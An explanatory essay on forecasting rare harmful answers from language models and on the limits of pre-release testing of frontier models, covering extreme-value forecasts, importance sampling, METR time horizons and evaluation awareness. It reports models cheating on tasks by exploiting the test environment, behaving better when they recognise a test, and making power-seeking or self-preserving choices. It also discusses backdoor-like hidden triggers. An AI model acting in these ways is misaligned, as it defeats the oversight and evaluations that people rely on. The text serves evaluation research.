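A few thousand answers from a hiring tool are enough to estimate an average over its applicants, but developers of language models often care more about the worst answers than the average one. Their test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts (the texts that users send), while widely used models answer billions a day. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 random test prompts, then by the rule of three its rate of harmful answers could still be 0.3%, or three million per billion.

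In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to use a small test with no failures to predict failures across many more prompts. Like the growth models for flight software, their method fits a line to the auditor's observations and extends it.

### A probability for every prompt

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal 999,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability, p.

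An auditor can measure p without seeing the behaviour. The probability of one exact answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has four tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 1%, the answer's probability is one in 100 million, and the auditor can calculate it from a single run of the model. This requires access to the token probabilities, which is a little more than black-box access.

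The calculation covers only one wording of a harmful answer, which could be phrased in many other ways. The auditor could instead draw many answers to each prompt and count the harmful ones. This requires only black-box access but takes far more computation.

The test shows whether the model refused each prompt and how likely that prompt is to elicit a failure. Two prompts that the model refused may have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 million and one in 1,000.

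### Extending the line

The forecast takes four steps. All logarithms are natural.

1. Convert each prompt's p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher p gives a higher score. The score can be any number, so wherever the line leads, the result converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S(ψ), the share of all prompts that score higher. With 1,000 test prompts, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
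3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares: log S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, find the score that one prompt in n exceeds. There S is 1/n, so −log n = aψ + b, and therefore

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

The last formula in Jones and colleagues has −b where this one has +b. The minus sign does not follow from their own line and looks like a misprint. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version with the plus sign.

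Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test of 1,000 prompts gives a = −8 and b = −27.9.

| Number of prompts (n) | Score of the worst prompt | Its chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test itself) | −2.62 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 1 million | −1.76 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | −0.90 | 8.6% |

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor, about 0.75 here. The forecast depends heavily on the sign of b, and with the formula as printed, it would be 99% for 100,000 prompts.

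Many low-risk prompts can also be dangerous together. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues use the same line to forecast this combined risk and the share of prompts whose p exceeds a chosen threshold.

### Why the points might form a line

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem resembles the better-known one about averages. The average of many independent draws usually tends towards a normal distribution. The maximum of many draws, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three distributions, if it settles down at all. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, under which the probability of exceeding x is

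S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the location and β the spread. For large x, the term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is small, and 1 − exp(−ε) is about ε when ε is small. Taking logarithms gives

log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β

This is a straight line with slope −1/β. If the highest score in a large batch of prompts follows a Gumbel distribution, the highest scores among individual prompts must become rarer in nearly the same way, so they should also lie close to a line.

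The theorem does not determine which of the three distributions applies. For the Gumbel, Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with training, in which a model's average error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Drawing more prompts is a little like searching harder for a bad one. They present this as an intuition and suggest that future work should check how well each distribution fits.

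The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the line stays straight. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it bends for normally distributed scores, even though the maximum of such scores tends towards a Gumbel distribution. The curve of log S keeps bending downwards, so a line fitted to the highest scores in a small test will overestimate the risk in a very large deployment. If the curve bends upwards instead, the forecast is too low.

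### How the forecasts did

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. They split these prompts at random into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, and compared the forecasts with what the deployment sets contained. They examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

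They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores rather than just the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
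| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts for the worst prompt used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and covered deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. In 72% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. Since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. The baseline hardly improved with larger tests, which suggests that typical prompts carry little information about the worst ones.

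As in fuzzing, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The line underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the line tends to overestimate, at least on these prompts.

Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller test, the researchers drew 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about three if the researchers had used the highest probability seen in the test as the forecast.

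The method also worked for forecasting power-seeking and self-preserving choices. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions a developer gives a model before any user arrives, and measured how likely each was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in a multiple-choice question. For the worst system prompt on each question, the forecast was off by five percentage points on average, and the baseline by 12. When no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half, the errors were closer, at 14 points for the forecast and 18 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in more open-ended situations.

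### Ten points and a long extrapolation

The ten points always span a tenfold range of rarity, from one prompt in a tenth of the test set to one in the whole set. In the invented example, the range is 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and a forecast for a billion prompts extends the line by another six powers of ten. The longest forecast in the published tests extended it by just under three powers of ten. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for larger deployments, but could not check this because it would have required millions or billions of prompts.

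A slope fitted to ten points can easily be wrong by a third. If the example's line passes through the same point at 1,000 prompts but has a slope of −12 instead of −8, the forecast becomes 1 in 12,000 for 100,000 prompts and 1.3% for a billion. With a slope of −6, the forecasts are 1 in 600 and 25%. The forecast is a best guess, like the Good-Turing estimate for fuzzers, and has no confidence bound.

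The forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because Jones and colleagues drew both sets from one pool. Real users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and attackers adapt their prompts to its weaknesses. The researchers did not study such changes.

### A group of prompts the line cannot show

Even with identical distributions, the line can miss a rare and separate group of bad prompts. Suppose that in the invented example one prompt in a million uses an obscure code, and that the model answers such prompts harmfully half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of including one. If it includes none, the group affects neither the ten highest scores nor the forecast. But a billion prompts would include about 1,000 from the group, and the model would answer about 500 of those harmfully.

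Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast's error into parts. One part comes from a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, and it always lowers the forecast. Chance variation in the top scores usually raises the forecast, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates.

The results were less reassuring for prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and tried to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. A plausible reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues had one model write all the prompts for a question, while real users write many different kinds. The difference could also come from the behaviour being forecast or the models tested.

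If a model's scores on common prompts reveal little about its scores on a rare kind, no method that uses only the common prompts can forecast scores on the rare ones, however well it fits the line. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the first to forecast the model's behavior on the second, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error.

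Researchers tried this on a model instructed to keep a password secret. About three prompts in 1,000 were specially optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. It also made leaks much less likely.

The method offers no protection against a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the training collection. Training a model to score well can also make the score a worse measure of safety. This score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. In a related experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum checked thousands of longer replies from larger trained models and found no leaks.

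### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability without waiting for the event to occur or extrapolating from a trend. The auditor samples from a distribution altered to make the event common, then weights each result to correct for the alteration.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied this to the choice of inputs. They took small models of one to four layers and asked how often a random input would make the model choose a particular next token, for each of eight artificial kinds of input, such as random strings of English words. They worked out the true probabilities by trying about 4.3 billion random inputs, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain random sampling would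 almost always have failed to produce the chosen token even once.

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling, favouring inputs likely to produce the token. Two others fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extended it into the tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it depends on finding inputs that trigger the behaviour, which may be impossible if the trigger is like the code of a combination lock. So Wu and Hilton remain interested in fitting distributions. Their experiments covered only single tokens, which a developer could filter out.

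Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept the prompt fixed and applied importance sampling to the answers. They first showed why one answer per prompt is not enough by sending 313 harmful requests to five models, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, always taking the likeliest next token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random tries |
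|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could account for part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge makes mistakes much less often than that, unless it is worse at judging the other models' refusals.

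To avoid drawing 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues make a less safe version of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction that separates the two, and partly remove it so that the model refuses less often. They can also blend this version with the original, or let the original take over after the first few tokens, so that the answers stay close to ones the original might give. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the original and the less safe version, the estimate from k answers is

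(1/k) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers

Suppose the original answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries, and the less safe version does so half the time. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the less safe version, so each gets a weight of 1/5,000. Among 500 answers from the less safe version, about 250 are harmful. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

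In the experiments, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to harmless questions, helping most when these behaviours were rare. However, 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to check estimates of much smaller probabilities. The estimates will also tend to be too low if the original model has a way of answering harmfully that the less safe version almost never uses.

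Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewording. They confirmed the general pattern with ordinary sampling on a subset of 100 requests, where Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. An accurate probability for one prompt can therefore be a poor estimate even for a prompt with nearly the same meaning.

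### From known prompts to new ones

To say anything about new prompts, the auditor again needs a bridging assumption. Angell and colleagues use a simple formula. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

They report that results from 30% of the reworded requests, about 2,300, gave accurate predictions for the remaining 5,400 or so. This was much easier than the task Jones and colleagues set themselves, because the remaining set was little more than twice the size of the test set. If the split was random across all the rewordings, as their description suggests, nearly every original request with a rewording in the remaining set also had one in the test set.

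The formula also cannot predict anything worse than the auditor has already seen. If no test prompt scores above τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance of exceeding τ is zero for any number of new prompts. Yet by the rule of three, finding no such score in 2,300 random prompts is compatible with about seven among the next 5,400. The line through the top ten scores can predict scores higher than that of the worst test prompt, but this assumes that the tail stays straight.

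Angell and colleagues suggest combining the methods by using their estimates in the forecast by Jones and colleagues, in place of the probability of one exact sentence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests the same use for another way of estimating each prompt's probability. Better estimates would make the ten points more accurate, but they would not reveal a group of prompts missing from the test set.

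Making a less safe version in this way requires white-box access, so outside auditors can use the method only on models whose weights they have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes RARETRAP, a method for auditors without that access. It estimates how probable a behaviour is across prompts and describes the kinds of prompt that produce the behaviour's most severe forms.

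## Testing frontier AI models before release

Forecasts of rare answers cover single replies to prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Before releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, a developer also wants to know what the model can do as an agent, working through long tasks with tools such as a code editor. Tests may not fully show this, because some real tasks are harder than any in the test set, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use.

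### Difficulty in human hours

METR, a research group, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes, and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

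METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead.
2. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
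4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the odds of success halve whenever the length doubles. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

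The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The horizon is also an average. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

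The measure seems fairly stable within the range of the tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

### "At least 16 hours"

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the flaw in FFmpeg, to its results. The model's horizon was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The news site The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

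Five tasks are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model solves three of them, and the five are like a random sample of very long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks is about 15% to 95%. If it solved all five, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it can solve more than 55% of such tasks. Running each task six times adds less information than it seems to, because runs on the same task often end the same way.

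Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that, to bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's estimate for it was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who stressed how noisy the estimate was.

The 223 shorter tasks also help determine the curve, so an estimate above 16 hours relies on the bridging assumption that the curve keeps its shape. In METR's formula, making a task ten times as long always reduces the odds of success by the same factor. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes,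 but outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian could find this flat stretch because the test set includes tasks of those lengths, but it has too few very long tasks to reveal a similar irregularity at 50 hours.

### Three scores for the same runs

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, which added to the difficulty caused by the length of the tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

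| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate of what the model achieves within the rules. It may understate the model's ability, since the model might have succeeded in some of those runs without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means, which may matter to someone worried about misuse but is a poor guide to whether the model can do the work. Discarding the runs left METR without data on several informative long tasks, and it biases the estimate upwards if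 the model cheats mostly on tasks it would otherwise fail.

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That approach is reasonable, but it replaces the assumption about the shape of the curve with an assumption that this model does not depart suddenly from the trend.

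### Longer tasks and messier ones

METR extended its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

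Longer tasks should make it easier to bracket the time horizons of strong models. But paying people to spend weeks on a test task is expensive, and when METR has to estimate how long a person would take instead, any error in the estimate carries over into the horizon.

Companies' records of their own work suggest that the kind of task matters as much as its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own.

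| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By the formula above, with b set to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 84% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half. Their success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

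In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. Horizons projected from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

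Part of this gap arises because METR bases its human times on people it hires who are new to each project. Naam accepts that an expert who knows the field might be as much as ten times as fast, which would still leave a factor of three or four. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with results that software can check, and its own research found that agents do worse on messier work. The companies' figures have weaknesses too, because they depend on internal estimates of human time and success. Even so, they are good evidence against assuming that a horizon measured on tidy software tasks applies to other work of the same length.

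### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and better tasks would not solve this problem. Volkswagen's software could recognise an emissions test by its published driving sequence, but a language model may react to anything that makes a situation look artificial.

Researchers can measure whether a model recognizes a test by asking it directly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given a random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 92%.

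Testers can also count how often a model mentions a possible test, unprompted, in its written reasoning. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, put the rate at about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. In 2026 METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but gave no rate.

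These percentages come from different models and different tests, so they don't form a trend. They also leave out cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. But a model that describes real conversations as possible tests just as often hasn't learned to tell the two apart.

Recognising a test matters for an audit only if it changes how the model behaves, and there is evidence that it does. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. In their tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also found causal evidence that the model took fewer covert actions when it was aware of being tested and more when it was not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

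Suppose a model takes no harmful action in 1,000 random tests, but it always behaves well when it recognises a test. The rule of three then applies only to the tests it didn't recognise, because the others could not have revealed a fault.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that could reveal a fault | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 800 | 0.375% |
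| 95% | 50 | 6% |

The tests that a model recognises as tests are probably not a random selection. Tests of rare and dangerous situations tend to look the most contrived, so a model may recognise nearly all of the tests that matter most and few of the others. A recognition rate of 20% could therefore do much more damage to the audit than the little it would do if the recognised tests were random.

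According to the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but the model mentioned tests so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Even with a clean result, the model would not have passed a severe test in Mayo's sense.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would notice more serious tendencies too. METR would be more worried by a later model with a much cleaner record, since that model might have learned to escape detection. That worry seems right, but the reassurance is weaker, because monitoring is most likely to catch conspicuous faults, and catching them is only limited evidence that it would catch subtle ones. METR thinks that a traditional evaluation before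 release can't settle the question, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### A limit on what random tests can show

In the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how much harm testing can miss in this way. An unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except under some condition, which could be that the situation does not look like a test. The condition holds with probability e under test and a higher probability d in use. Loss measures harm from 0 to 1, and L is the difference between the model's average loss when the condition holds and when it does not.

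An auditor runs m random tests and estimates the model's average loss in use. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error for at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe, is at least

(dL/4) × (1 − e)^m

Suppose the condition holds in one in 10,000 tests but in 20% of real use, and that it causes the maximum difference in loss. With e = 1/10,000, m = 1,000, d = 0.2 and L = 1, the bound is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045.

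To see why, suppose the safe model's loss is 0 and the unsafe model's is 0.2. There is a 90.5% chance that none of the 1,000 tests meets the condition. If none does, the auditor gets the same record from either model, and the best worst-case estimate is 0.1, which is off by 0.1 for either model. The expected error is therefore about 0.09. Srivastava's general bound is half that because one step of the proof is looser than necessary.

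The auditor needs about 30,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of encountering the condition at least once, by the rule of three in reverse. After that many tests, the bound on the error has fallen to about 0.0025.

The preprint's abstract claims much more, that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk while the expected number of tests meeting the condition stays small. But an auditor doesn't have to test at random. For auditors who choose their inputs, Srivastava's bound is

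(eL/4) × (1 − me)

With the same numbers, this is about 0.00002, or about 2,000 times smaller. It is smaller because the proof has to make every possible choice of input equally unhelpful, so it scatters the condition at random over the whole input space. On average, the condition is then as rare in real use as in testing, so the auditor can miss little harm. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction cannot make d much larger than e.

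Srivastava needs an assumption from cryptography to get a condition that is common in use but out of reach of chosen tests. The condition depends on a secret, like the code of the combination lock, and whoever supplies the inputs in use knows the secret. If certain mathematical functions are as hard to reverse as cryptographers believe, an auditor with realistic computing power has practically no chance of producing an input that meets the condition. Srivastava notes that the result fails if the auditor has a way to calculate the function that the model uses to check the secret.

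This could describe a deliberate backdoor, but not ordinary users, who hold no secret. Srivastava's everyday examples are a self-driving car whose owner lives in a snowy region and a language model whose users write toxic messages. An auditor who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. The broad claim about black-box testing therefore depends on either random testing or the cryptographic assumption. Srivastava also notes that the results concern worst-case models and do not show that typical trained models behave like this.

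A model that recognises tests is an intermediate case. Its auditor knows roughly what condition changes the model's behaviour, but may find it hard to produce because a test has to resemble real use in every respect the model notices. More realistic tests can help, since the auditor doesn't need to know a secret to produce the condition.

### Evidence from a probe

With white-box access, evaluators can also study such a condition using a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the condition holds, for example whether the model is treating its input as a test. Suppose the probe flags 90% of the inputs where the condition holds (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the others (its specificity). Srivastava defines a probe's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.8 here. A probe that guesses at random has a quality of zero.

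The share of flagged inputs needs correcting for the probe's mistakes:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / quality

If the probe flags 26% of real inputs, the estimate is (0.26 − 0.10)/0.8 = 20%. About 1,150 random inputs from real use are enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of inputs needed does not depend on how rarely the condition occurs in tests, which is an advantage over random black-box testing.

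Srivastava's full result goes further and estimates the average loss. For a quality g, an acceptable error r and a chance η of exceeding it, the theorem asks for

18/(g²r²) × ln(12/η)

inputs from real use, and as many from tests. With a quality of 0.8, an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, that is about 62,000 of each.

This part of the preprint seems wrong, because the formulas that correct the losses for the probe's mistakes leave out how many inputs the probe flagged. In the example with the 90% probe, suppose the condition always causes a loss of 1 and nothing else causes any. The true average loss is 0.20, but the formulas give about 0.11, even with unlimited inputs from real use. The auditor also doesn't need a probe to estimate the average loss if they have real inputs and can score the model's answers. Averaging the losses on about 740 of those inputs would give the same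 accuracy without access to the model's internals. A probe is more useful when nobody can judge the answers reliably, or when the auditor wants to know why a model behaved well.

Anthropic examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed better in tests because it recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model associated with this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. This supports the view that recognition was improving the test results, at least in part.

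All such evidence depends on the probe working on the inputs in question. If the probe in the example caught only 10% of the cases instead of 90%, it would flag 10% of inputs, the same as its false alarm rate, and the estimated share would be zero. To measure a probe's sensitivity, researchers need examples where they already know the condition holds. They can write prompts that look like tests and prompts that look real, but a probe that separates these may have learned to detect the writers' style.

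The calculation also needs inputs from real use, which don't exist before release. An auditor can substitute recorded conversations with an older model. Srivastava shows that if the probabilities of the substitutes differ from those of real inputs by at most τ in total, the resulting error in the average loss is at most τ × L. But nobody can measure τ until people start using the new model.

### Declaring the assumptions

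Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. They say most evaluations assume that the developer has thought of all the important ways the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous real ones, and that the testers have brought out the model's full ability. A model can fail a task it is able to do if it is given poor instructions or tools. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions.

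Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions can't be well justified at present. They propose halting development if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or the developer's justification is inadequate.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows why it is useful to state assumptions. A report that gave only the 11.3-hour horizon would have hidden a choice that can change the result by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026) checked a developer's justification when it reviewed the section on AI research in a risk report that Anthropic published in February. METR did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had used a survey about how people used its model, and METR considered the results weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR could make these criticisms because Anthropic had set out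 its argument.

The proposal to halt development is more demanding. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that many of the assumptions have no good justification today, a strict regulator would have to stop most work on frontier models. People who think the danger is great enough may accept that. Others could still adopt the requirement to declare assumptions, which doesn't depend on what a regulator does with them.

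### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't check some of these assumptions. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedded evaluators, people from independent organisations who work inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from agents that AI developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR reports that, apart from exceptions it names, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

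METR later spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR saw internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviewed staff. An important piece of evidence was the scores of every model the company had built, including three stronger than any it had released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An evaluator with access only to released models could not have calculated this rate.

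The public can check much less of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions, because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it described what kind of evidence was missing. But Rodriguez reports that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on that figure. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

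For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential material, and it did not change any conclusions because of the review. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

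An evaluator embedded in an AI company could in principle work on both gaps between tests and use. Records of agents doing the company's own work show how they handle tasks that no benchmark includes. Most of the work in those records is real, so they may be more informative than another set of artificial tests for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. But the records come from the company's own staff and projects, and people who use the model after its release will ask it to do other things.
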